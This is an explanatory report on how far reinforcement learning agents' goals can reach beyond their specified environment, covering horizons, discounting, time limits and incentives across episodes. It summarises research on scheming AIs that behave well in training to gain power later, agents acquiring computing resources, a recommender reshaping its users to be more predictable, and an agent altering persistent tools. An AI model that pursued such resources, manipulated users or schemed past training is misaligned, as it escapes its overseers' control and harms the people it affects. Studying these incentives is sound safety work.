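# Environment boundaries and the scope of goals in reinforcement learning agents

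## The agent, its environment and its objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical score. The program is called the agent, the score is called the reward, and whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and language models that work through mathematics problems.

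Before training starts, designers decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what earns reward. These decisions define a small world, such as a board with stones on it, that is separate from the much larger world containing the agent's computer. People who deploy an agent built for the small world need to know whether its goals could extend into the larger one, because goals about its own hardware call for different precautions from goals about a board. The answer depends on how far into the future rewards count, what the agent's outputs can physically affect, what the agent can represent, and what training has actually produced.

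### The interaction loop

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent and the environment as interacting in a loop. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes, partly in response, and one step later the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The record of every action, observation and reward up to step t is called the history. Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a₁, o₁, r₁, …, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ.

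A policy is a rule that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities for its next action. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines both the agent and the environment in terms of the history alone. The agent is any function from histories to probabilities over actions, and the environment is any function from a history and an action to probabilities over the next observation. Under this definition, a board, a robot's joints or a whole planet could equally be the environment, as long as it responds to the agent's actions.

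*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment. So does the computation of the reward, even if it happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and must be something the agent cannot change at will. This boundary is a stipulation of the mathematical model and does not determine where the reward is physically computed.

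The quantity that the agent should make large is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come after step t:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and at γ = 1 all rewards count in full. An action's outcome usually depends partly on chance, so training and planning aim to maximize the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes. This is usually the agent's objective.

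Many tasks break into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze. An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends in a terminal state, after which the environment resets and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. For these tasks, the sum in the formula stops at the episode's last step. Other tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, continue without a natural break.

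### A Go program and its specified environment

One example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself on a computer in a data centre. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for the larger share of the board. The example is modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's set-up in enough detail to write down the specified environment, which is the rules or program that the designers wrote to turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards.

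- **Observations.** The network receives 17 grids of 361 zeros and ones. Sixteen of them show where each player's stones stand, now and in the seven preceding positions, and the last shows whose turn it is.
- **Actions.** There are 362: a stone on any of the 361 points, or a pass. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.
- **Changes of state.** The rules of Go determine what each move does to the board. The opponent's moves come from the same network.
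- **Reward.** A win gives +1 and a loss −1, and nothing before the end of the game earns anything. (The algorithm also has a 0 for draws, which chess needs.)

With γ = 1, the return from any position in a game is simply that game's final result.

No variable in this list stands for a processor, memory, electricity or a person, although training involved all of them. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the networks, and the Go run took 34 hours and 21 million games. If the run had used half as many processors, each move would still have had the same consequences on the board and earned the same reward.

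The list also separates into two parts that designers can vary independently. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, uses "environment" only for the states, actions and changes of state. It puts the reward, the starting positions, the discount factor and the horizon (the span of steps that count) under "task". The specified environment includes both, but the distinction is still useful because two programs can share a board and rules and have different objectives.

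In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained QZero, a Go program with 362 actions, for five months on a single machine with seven graphics processors. The winner of each game receives a reward of 5 plus a bonus of 2 × log₁₀(1 + margin of victory), and the loser receives the negative of that total. Liu and Wang added the bonus because earlier Go programs stop competing for points once the result is hard to reverse.

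The bonus affects more than the endgame, because it can make a gamble worth more than a certain win. Suppose White can take a certain win by half a point, or gamble on a 90% chance of winning by 50.5 points against a 10% chance of losing by 1.5. With rewards of +1 and −1, the safe win is worth 1 and the gamble 0.8. Under the QZero formula, the safe win is worth about 5.35 and the gamble about 7.0. An assessor who knows only that a program "plays Go to win" does not know its objective and has to read the code that computes the reward.

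### Three things that "environment" can mean

The specified environment is one of three things people mean by "environment". Another is the modelled environment, which is whatever the agent's model, or its set of hypotheses, can represent. The widest is the physical surroundings, which are everything that the agent's outputs can affect or that can affect its inputs, including hardware.

The Go program's modelled environment is close to the specified one but not identical. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and its designers gave the search perfect knowledge of the rules. But each search simulates games of self-play, so in a match against a different program, the specified environment contains that program, while AlphaZero's model contains a copy of AlphaZero as the opponent.

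QZero has a different gap, because its network's input doesn't show whether the previous move was a pass. Liu and Wang's game code tracks this because two passes in a row end the game, but the network receives only two grids. One shows the stones and any point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture, and the other shows whose turn it is. Two situations that differ only in whether the opponent has just passed therefore give the network identical inputs, although passing would end the game in only one of them.

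What the network can represent also depends on what it has trained on, so a general algorithm can still produce a specialised network. Silver and colleagues applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

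A Go program's physical surroundings extend far beyond the game. They include the chips that compute each move, the memory that holds the network's weights, the power supply, the engineers who can stop the run and the people who later study the games. The program and these surroundings affect each other. A fault in a memory chip could change the program's next move, even though the rules of Go don't cover hardware. Computing a move also draws current and gives off heat.

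The language-model agent in *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve with experience, also plays Go, but inside a very different boundary. It plays through a computer, where it can run shell commands and Python code, read a directory of existing tools, and write files to another directory that lasts for one game. It has at most 32 calls to the model per game and submits its moves through a small programming interface. If one of its calculations runs past the time limit, it gets one last chance to submit a legal move, without those tools, or it forfeits the game. The clock and the file system are therefore part of this agent's specified environment, and a slow calculation can make it lose. The Go network has nothing comparable, since its only output is a choice among 362 moves.

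### The objective and the learned goal

The objective is the quantity that training or planning maximises. The learned goal is what the trained agent pursues, and it may differ from the objective. Textbooks tend to treat the two as the same. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, for example, informally describes the agent's goal as maximising the total reward it receives. Training shapes the agent more indirectly. AlphaZero's training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce two errors, the gap between the predicted and actual results of games and the gap between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search. A further term keeps the weights small. This process favours weights that gave good outputs in the games played, but it does not give the network an instruction to win. AlphaZero's search does apply the real scoring rules whenever a simulated game reaches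 its end, so the playing program contains part of the objective. Abel and colleagues keep the objective separate by defining the agent as a function from histories to actions, with no reward inside it. Maximising performance is the problem of the designer who chooses among such functions.

Liu and Wang gave White 7.5 points of compensation for moving second in every training game, and neither of the network's input grids encodes that number. If the operators lowered it to 0.5, Black would need a lead of only one point on the board to win. The network's valuations would not change, and as Black it would presumably keep playing for a lead of eight. We could not tell from its moves whether it had learned a goal of leading by eight, or a goal of winning combined with an outdated belief about the compensation.

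### AIXI, the idealised case

The Go network can represent very little. AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is at the other extreme. It is the best-known universal learner, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, describes AIXI as a reinforcement learner with unbounded rationality and few assumptions about its environment.

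AIXI starts with all the computer programs that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives each one an initial weight, with more for shorter programs. After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that predicted what happened. It then picks the action with the highest expected return, averaged over the remaining programs by weight. As Aslanides explains, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, and AIXI avoids this by giving every program a nonzero initial weight.

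If AIXI received the same board positions and the same +1 and −1 rewards as the Go program, its hypotheses would include both the bare rules of Go and a program that simulates a data centre in which a server runs a game of Go. The simulation is presumably much longer and would start with much less weight, but the Go network cannot express that hypothesis at all.

No real computer can run AIXI, and it also has theoretical defects. Aslanides reports proofs by other researchers that it explores too little to be optimal in the long run and that it can perform badly with some choices of initial weights. AIXI is also a dualistic agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations, whereas an embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. This report uses AIXI as a limiting case. If even AIXI could not form a goal of some kind from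 a given stream of observations and rewards, a practical agent with the same stream and a narrower set of hypotheses would be unlikely to.

### Four questions for an assessor

Answering four questions settles whether a particular event, such as technicians moving the Go program to a faster processor, falls within the program's goals. It makes sense to ask them in this order, because the early ones can be answered from the code and the wiring alone, while the last requires evidence about the trained agent's behaviour.

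1. **Does the objective count the event?** The Go program's reward depends on the result of the game and on nothing else, so a faster processor earns nothing in itself. That does not close the case, since an event that earns nothing can still be a means to one that does.

2. **Can the agent's actions affect it?** The program outputs moves. For a move to bring about a change of processor, there has to be a channel, a causal route from the agent's actions to something outside the specified environment. A technician who watches the games and upgrades the machine when play is poor would be one.

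3. **Can the agent represent it?** An agent that cannot represent processors might still affect them by accident, but it could not plan to. The same question applies to the reward, where an agent may or may not be able to tell a win from the number that the machine records for a win.

4. **Does the trained agent pursue it?** The objective cannot answer this, because the learned goal may differ from it in either direction: the agent may ignore something that its objective counts, or pursue something that its objective does not.

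## Which future events the objective counts

An event counts towards an agent's objective if some reward depends on it and that reward falls within the horizon. The code that computes the reward determines whether the first condition holds. For the second, an assessor needs to know how the designers add up rewards over time. They can stop at a fixed step, discount later rewards or take a long-run average, and an action that is worth taking under one method may not be under another.

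### Three ways to add up rewards

The return formula in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* covers both fixed horizons and discounting if its sum ends with the term γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹R_T, where T is the last step that counts. With a fixed horizon, T is finite and γ can be 1, which gives every reward up to step T full weight and excludes later rewards. With discounting, T can be infinite as long as γ is below 1. The textbook rules out combining an infinite T with γ = 1 because the sum could then be infinite. For example, an agent earning 1 at every step and an agent earning 2 would both have infinite returns, so they could not be ranked by return.

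Discounting has no cut-off, because the weight of a reward k steps away, γᵏ⁻¹, shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away from about 0.00004 to about 0.37, a factor of more than 8,000.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), converts γ into a number of steps: 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. It equals the sum of all the discount weights, but it is only a rough guide to where the weight lies, since the first 100 steps at γ = 0.99 carry about 63% of the total. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define the horizon more exactly as the number of steps needed to exceed a chosen share of the total weight. For a share of 99%, that is 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

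The third method is to average. Abel and colleagues give average reward as an alternative to discounted reward. In simplified form, it is

r = lim (k → ∞) of (1/k) × E[Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + Rₜ₊ₖ]

where E stands for the expected value. A reward a billion steps away counts as much as the next one, but no finite stretch of rewards affects the average at all.

The Go program has a final step and γ = 1, so a win after 150 moves earns as much as a win after 300. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise about a robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The robot's return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so it has no incentive to hurry. If the Go program used γ = 0.99, a win 100 moves away would be worth about 0.37 and a win 200 moves away about 0.14, so the objective would favour quick wins and drawn-out losses.

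### When acquiring a resource pays

Suppose an agent can spend ten steps acquiring something useful, such as a better tool or more computing power. It gives up 1 unit of reward per step during those steps and earns an extra 0.2 per step afterward.

With a fixed horizon of H steps and no discounting, the net gain is 0.2 × (H − 10) − 10. This is zero at H = 60 and positive for longer horizons. The acquisition takes ten steps, and the gain of 0.2 per step then takes another 50 steps to offset the loss of 10.

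With discounting and no final step, the early losses add up to (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) and the later gains to 0.2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). The gains are larger when 1.2γ¹⁰ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.982. At that threshold, the effective horizon is about 55 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Net value of the acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | less than 10⁻⁴⁵ | −5.8 |
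| 0.95 | 20 | less than 10⁻²² | −5.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 | +8.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 | +188 |

Under average reward, the acquisition is always worthwhile, because the one-off loss of 10 vanishes when spread over an unlimited number of steps, while the extra 0.2 per step remains. This would be true even if the loss were ten million. The average would also be the same if the agent waited a million steps before starting, so this objective favours any lasting improvement but gives no reason to make it soon.

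Averaging can also cancel the effect of γ. Suppose the designers of a never-ending task score a policy by averaging its discounted returns from every step. Each reward then counts once at full weight, once at weight γ, once at γ², and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1−γ). The score is the average reward multiplied by this constant, so policies rank in the same order for every value of γ. The thresholds above apply to an agent that compares discounted returns from its current step.

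More generally, if an acquisition lowers reward by c per step for n steps and then raises it by g per step, it increases total reward when an undiscounted horizon exceeds n(1 + c/g) steps, or increases discounted reward when γⁿ exceeds c/(c + g). The required horizon can be short. If an acquisition lowers reward by 1 for one step and then raises it by 1 per step, any horizon longer than two steps is enough.

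The textbook's recycling robot shows this with a battery. The robot earns reward for each can it collects. When its charge is low, it can search, wait for someone to bring a can, or recharge, which earns nothing on that step. With γ = 0, it would never recharge as long as waiting brought in any cans. Suppose that searching yields two cans per step and waiting yields one, that each search has a 50% chance of running the charge from high to low, and that searching on a low charge nearly always ends in a rescue that incurs a large penalty. Recharging then beats waiting once γ exceeds 2/3, an effective horizon of three steps. A designer who shortens the horizon as a safety measure stops the agent from giving up immediate reward for distant gains, but not for quick gains like this one.

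Fixed horizons and discounting also differ in when the agent should invest. If the ten-step acquisition stays available, an agent with a fixed final step and no discounting should refuse it once fewer than 60 steps remain. A discounting agent with no final step faces the same comparison at every step, so it should invest at the first opportunity or never. Some designers combine a deadline with discounting, and at γ = 0.99 the acquisition is then worthwhile only if at least 85 steps remain.

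### What a horizon leaves open

A short horizon does not confine an agent in space, because neither T nor γ measures distance. An event anywhere is within the scope of the objective if it raises reward soon enough. For example, a trading program that places one order per second, with γ = 0.9 and a reward for each second's profit, has an effective horizon of ten seconds. That is long enough for an order to move prices on another continent and for that movement to change the program's profit.

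The language-model agent that plays Go through a computer is a less clear-cut case. It loses if its calculations overrun and it then fails to submit a legal move. If it could run a command that freed up processor time, the benefit might arrive within a single move, in which case even a one-move horizon would count it.

Lengthening the horizon has a limit of its own: it does not bring in events on which reward never depends. Suppose technicians repaint the data centre while the Go program is playing, and the paint has no effect on any game. The return is the same with or without the new paint, and no choice of T or γ can create a difference. (Switching the machine off is a harder case, which turns on whether the hardware belongs to the environment.)

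The objective doesn't count an event that never affects the reward within the horizon, but a longer horizon gives indirect effects more time to reach the reward. An agent controlling a chemical plant might have no reason to maintain a pump if its horizon is an hour, because a neglected pump will last that long. With a horizon of a year, the pump's condition affects the return. To rule an event out on this basis, an assessor has to check every route from the event to the reward that takes less time than the horizon.

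### Steps and clock time

A horizon is measured in steps, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that steps need not be fixed intervals of real time. They can be any successive stages of decision-making. In Go, each step is a move. If the operators pause a game for a week between two moves, the next reward is still the same number of steps away and has the same weight in the objective.

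The same γ can therefore correspond to very different amounts of time. A simulated hopping robot that takes a million steps in about two hours completes 100 steps in under a second, while an agent that makes one decision per day needs more than three months. If designers make a robot's control loop run ten times as fast without changing γ, they also cut the robot's horizon to a tenth in clock time.

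When the agent is a language model, its designers must also choose what counts as a step. Luo and colleagues describe agents whose actions are text, generated one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Suppose someone trained the language-model Go agent with γ = 0.999 and a single reward at the end of the game. If each of its 32 possible calls to the model is a step, the final reward has a weight of about 0.97 at the first call. If each token is a step and the agent writes 10,000 of them, the weight at the first token is about 0.00005. An assessor therefore needs to know what one step is as well as the value of γ.

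Designers can make clock time count. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) work with semi-Markov decision processes, in which a single transition can last for many basic steps or for a period of continuous time. The discount can then depend on how long a transition takes, so a slow action reduces the value of all later rewards. A simpler way is to build a clock into the task, as the designers of the language-model Go agent did by limiting calculation time. Seconds then matter even if the objective counts only moves.

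### Time limits in training

Many agents train in episodes that stop after a set number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for this. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. Other times the task has no natural end, and the designers reset the environment only to give the agent more varied experience. The two cases call for different objectives, even though the training runs can look identical.

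If the time limit is part of the task, the objective ignores rewards after it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state problem. In the first state, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, and it receives a penalty of 1 for every step it spends there. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, so that the episode ends before the agent receives any penalty.

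An agent can do this only if it can tell how much time remains. Without that information, the last step looks like all the others, and the best it can do is never jump. Pardo and colleagues therefore add the remaining time to the agent's input. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot with a limit of 300 steps, the agent that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the fall lay beyond the horizon and so did not reduce its total reward.

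When the limit is only a training convenience, the calculation depends on bootstrapping, which means using the agent's own estimate of a state's value in place of the rewards it has not yet seen. After moving to a new state s′ and receiving reward r, a typical algorithm adjusts the value of the previous state towards

- r, if the episode has ended;
- r + γv(s′), if it has not, where v(s′) is the estimated value of s′.

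According to Pardo and colleagues, a common mistake is to use the first line when an episode reaches its time limit. This assigns no value to anything after the limit, which amounts to training for the fixed horizon. Their method, partial-episode bootstrapping, uses the second line at a time limit and keeps the first for real endings, such as a fall.

One experiment compared three agents on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, staying still cost nothing, and every episode ended after three steps or on reaching a goal. The standard agent, which treated running out of time as a real ending and did not observe the remaining time, always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not arrive in time. The agent that observed the remaining time went to the nearer goal if it could reach it, and otherwise stayed where it was. The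 agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the goal worth 50.

That last agent had learned to make journeys longer than any episode it had experienced. Bootstrapping made this possible by updating each cell's value from the value of the next cell. The cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. At γ = 0.99, a cell two moves away is worth 0.99 × 49 − 1, or about 47.5, and a cell four moves away is worth about 44.6. A three-step episode can't reach the goal from four moves away, but episodes start in random cells, so each move along the route appears in some episode and the goal's value can spread back through all of them.

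The effect was much larger in the hopping simulation. After training on episodes of a few hundred steps, the agent with partial-episode bootstrapping could hop for at least a million steps, even though its γ of 0.99 gave it an effective horizon of only 100 steps. The horizon moves forward with the agent, so at each step the objective counts roughly the next hundred steps. A short horizon limits how far ahead consequences count, but the agent may keep acting for much longer.

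An assessor therefore can't infer the horizon from the length of the training episodes. Three-step episodes can produce an agent that plans over many more steps, depending on which line of the update the code applies at a timeout. Bootstrapping adds the value of continuing from the last state as if no reset had happened. Pardo and colleagues' method never treats the start of the next episode as a consequence of the last action, so it does not by itself create an incentive to influence later episodes.

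### How far ahead a universal learner can look

An objective can count events so distant that no agent could reliably learn how to bring them about. Lattimore and Hutter prove a version of this for agents that, like AIXI, begin without knowing which computable environment they are in. They consider only deterministic environments and allow any discount function whose weights have a finite sum. They allow this range partly because a fixed discount factor γ gives an agent the same effective horizon throughout its life, whereas people generally become less short-sighted with age.

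Their standard is that, in every such environment, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value should shrink to zero over time. They call this weak asymptotic optimality. The agent may go on making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. (A stronger standard, under which the shortfall itself must shrink to zero, is out of reach for every computable discount function, because an agent that met it would eventually stop exploring and could miss a later change.)

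With ordinary discounting at a fixed γ, an agent that meets the weaker standard exists, although no deterministic program could implement it. The agent mostly follows the best plan for the first environment on its list that fits everything it has seen. It occasionally acts at random, in bursts that grow longer but take up a shrinking share of its time. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed effective horizon, and from then on each one has some chance of including the actions that would expose an error in the agent's model that reduces its reward.

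Lattimore and Hutter then give the reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). These weights fall so slowly that the effective horizon grows with the agent's age. About half of the remaining weight lies more than 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000, and more than a million steps ahead at step one million. For this discount function, no agent, computable or not, meets even the weaker standard.

The proof uses two environments that look the same to the agent. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another always gives slightly less. In the second, taking the inferior action on every step from some late step t until step 2t makes that action give a reward of 1 from then on. An agent that keeps making such long trials loses too much reward in the first environment, because each trial takes up half of the agent's steps so far. An agent that eventually stops making them never finds the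 reward of 1 in the second environment, even though it is close enough to matter under this discount function.

These results concern behaviour in the infinite long run, and Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that people usually care about much shorter timescales. The obstacle they describe also applies there, because an agent may have to forgo other rewards for a thousand steps to learn about a reward that takes a thousand steps to earn. A far-sighted objective can therefore count a distant event long before the agent has any good way to learn what would cause it.

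## Whether training rewards effects beyond one episode

Training can favour agents that give up reward in one episode to earn more in the next, even when the objective excludes everything after the end of an episode. Whether it does depends on which action the algorithm credits with each reward and on what carries over between episodes, neither of which follows from what the designers call an episode.

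### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a unit that seems natural to the designers, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot, and they give a reward at the end of it. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively penalises the model for ignoring the action's consequences. A consequence falls inside this span only if it happens and then affects the updates to the model's weights.

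Suppose training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. The incentivized episode can then last six months at most, because no update could have responded to anything later. The limit shrinks as training goes on, so for an action taken on 1 June, only one month of consequences could have affected an update. The incentivized episode may be much shorter than this limit, and a model may still learn a goal that reaches beyond it.

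The intuitive episode can be too short as well as too long. Language models are trained to predict the next token, but Carlsmith points out that treating each prediction as its own episode would be a mistake for transformers, the networks behind most of these models. A transformer reuses intermediate results from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so errors on later tokens adjust the earlier computation. Training therefore favours computation that helps predict later tokens.

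*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. A single transcript can contain two episodes, for example if a model gets one reward for doing a task and another for reporting honestly on how it did it. Several transcripts can also form one episode if they share a reward for their combined work. By this definition, a game of self-play in Go contains two episodes, because White's moves share one result and Black's share the opposite one. If the algorithm rewarded every move with the sum of both results, the reward would always be zero and the network would never learn to win.

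### An objection to the definition

A commenter on the online version of Carlsmith's passage argued that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith had written that we know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences beyond this period. The commenter replied that a definition can establish which events do the incentivizing, but not what they incentivize.

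Suppose developers could read a network's internal workings very well, and rewarded the model today whenever they found signs that it cared about next year. Every cause of an update would lie in the present, but the training would clearly push the model towards caring about next year. The commenter compares this to keeping x² small by keeping x small. If two quantities are reliably correlated, pressure on one also affects the other, so the strength of the correlation matters more than whether the pressure is direct.

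This objection defeats any argument that infers how far ahead a model's goals reach from the length of the incentivized episode. Carlsmith partly concedes this in the same passage. He accepts that training pushes towards a longer-term goal when that goal earns more reward even within the episode, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more of the model's capacity for the task. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because consequences after the episode never affect an update.

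The objection does not refute the narrower causal claim that nothing that happened in August 2023 could have corrected a model whose training ended in July. The commenter accepts this claim and proposes treating all of training as the episode. That is a safe upper limit, but it is too coarse to help an assessor much, because some algorithms give an action no credit for its effects even one day later.

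### Taking 1 or giving 10

In Carlsmith's example of such a case, an agent makes one choice per day, and the designers call each day an episode. The agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. An agent that gives with probability q earns an average of 1 + 9q per day in the long run, so always giving earns 10 a day and always taking earns 1.

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely when they earn more reward. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the size of each adjustment is the reward multiplied by a factor that points towards the action just chosen. If a single parameter sets q through the standard S-shaped (logistic) function, this factor is 1 − q after giving and −q after taking. At q = 0.5, there are four equally likely kinds of day:

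| Yesterday's agent | Today's agent | Today's reward | Push towards giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave | gives | 10 | +5 |
| gave | takes | 11 | −5.5 |
| took | gives | 0 | 0 |
| took | takes | 1 | −0.5 |

The average push is −0.25, so the agent learns to take. A gift from yesterday makes today's updates larger in both directions, but today's choice can't change whether the gift arrived. The gift's effects on the updates therefore cancel on average, leaving only the effect of the 1 unit gained by taking. For any q between 0 and 1, the average push is −q(1 − q), which is negative.

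The result is the same if the update depends on how much better the day went than expected. At q = 0.5 the expected reward is 5.5, and subtracting it changes the four pushes to +2.25, −2.75, −2.75 and +2.25, which still average −0.25. Carlsmith was unsure whether the result would hold in this case, because a day that starts with a gift goes much better than expected, which might reinforce the policy that led to it.

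Today's gift affects tomorrow's update by raising tomorrow's reward, but the algorithm credits the 10 units to tomorrow's actions. An assessor therefore needs to check both whether a consequence can reach an update and whether that update credits the action that caused the consequence. If the designers changed the return to include the next day's reward with weight γ, giving would yield the higher return whenever γ exceeded 0.1.

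Q-learning can produce a different outcome even when γ is 0. It keeps an estimate of each action's worth, called a Q-value, and usually chooses the action with the higher one. In this example there is nothing to observe, so the Q-value can simply be the average reward on the days when the agent chose that action:

Q(give) = 10 × P(yesterday's agent gave, given that today's gives)

Q(take) = 1 + 10 × P(yesterday's agent gave, given that today's takes)

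Giving has the higher Q-value when the chance that yesterday's agent gave is more than 0.1 higher on days when today's agent gives than on days when it takes. If the agent gave with the same probability every day, independently of other days, this chance would not differ and taking would have the higher Q-value. But a learning agent changes its behaviour over time. Suppose it gives 95% of the time for 100 days, then 5% of the time for another 100. Ignoring the day of the switch, yesterday's agent gave on about 90% of the giving days and about 10% of the taking days. Q(give) is then about 9.05 and Q(take) about 1.95. Giving looks better because the agent did most of its giving in a period when it was also receiving gifts.

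The preference for giving is unstable, though. While the agent mostly gives, it occasionally tries taking and usually earns 11, which gradually raises Q(take). If Q(take) becomes the higher value, the agent switches to taking, the gifts stop, and Q(take) falls again. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a related theoretical result from Bell and colleagues (2021). When rewards depend on the agent's own policy, learners that rely on estimated values can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which roughly means one that still looks best once the agent has adopted it. Always giving is not ratifiable, because an agent that has always given earns 11 by taking and only 10 by giving.

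### The experiments of 2020

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on a similar problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. In their test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. The agent observes nothing, and its discount factor γ is 0, so its stated objective favours defecting every time. An agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

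It is harder for an averaging learner to fail this test than to start giving in Carlsmith's example. By the same calculation, cooperation has the higher average reward only if the chance of earlier cooperation is more than 0.5 higher on steps when the agent cooperates than on steps when it doesn't.

Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of agents from the top 20%. This selection process is an outer loop around ordinary training. It scored each agent by its reward on the last step before selection. The agents still learned with γ = 0 and the rewards were unchanged, but agents in large populations with frequent selection often ended up cooperating.

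One explanation is that selection spans more than one step, so an agent can benefit from having cooperated earlier. Krueger and colleagues tested this by using REINFORCE as the outer loop to optimize total reward over several steps. Cooperation appeared only when the outer loop covered more than one step.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 1/2 on that step, and selection copies it. If it defects again, it earns −1/2, less than the 0 that a steady cooperator earns. Defectors therefore do well only on the step when they switch, and selection tends to remove those that keep defecting.

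Q-learning sometimes failed without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, agents cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the experiments from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the failures they describe most closely, the cooperation rate stayed at around 80–90%. The failures occurred only when the agent began with an invented memory of defecting after a defection and receiving −0.5, and its first real step followed a cooperative move. Without this set-up, every agent learned to defect. In the cooperating runs, both Q-values stayed around −0.07, as the instability described above would produce.

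The proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. Cooperating then benefits the next agent to arrive and gives the cooperator no advantage in selection. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in populations of ten with selection after every step. No Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time when context swapping was used.

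In a simulated news service, a recommender predicted which articles users would click, and its recommendations changed both the users' interests and which users returned. It could therefore improve its accuracy by making its audience more predictable. Population-based training raised accuracy and also changed the audience faster, but it increased the amount of change only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it suits this environment poorly because the simulated audiences drift apart, so the best recommendations differ between copies of the environment.

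No replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The policies in the prisoner's dilemma were tiny (REINFORCE adjusted a single number), so the cooperation rates are weak evidence of how often training would have this effect on a current language model. They do show that a designer can set γ to 0 and still get an agent that sacrifices immediate reward for later reward.

### What to check in a real training run

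Some developers now reward effects across episodes on purpose. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents on a series of attempts at a task, and the return for each action includes a term for later attempts. The reward for an attempt is its improvement over the one before. With two attempts that score R₁ and R₂, and no discounting within an attempt, the return for an action in the first is

R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁) = (1 − γ)R₁ + γR₂

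where γ is the discount factor between attempts. At γ = 0.6, it is worth losing 1 point on the first attempt to gain more than about 0.67 on the second. At γ = 1, the first attempt's score does not count at all, and its only value is in helping the second.

An assessor can find an objective like this by reading the code that computes the return. The following features are also worth checking for, because they can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

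- **State that survives a reset.** Files, caches, databases and users' opinions can all outlast an episode. If the language-model Go agent could change the existing tools that it reads, for example, it could affect later games.

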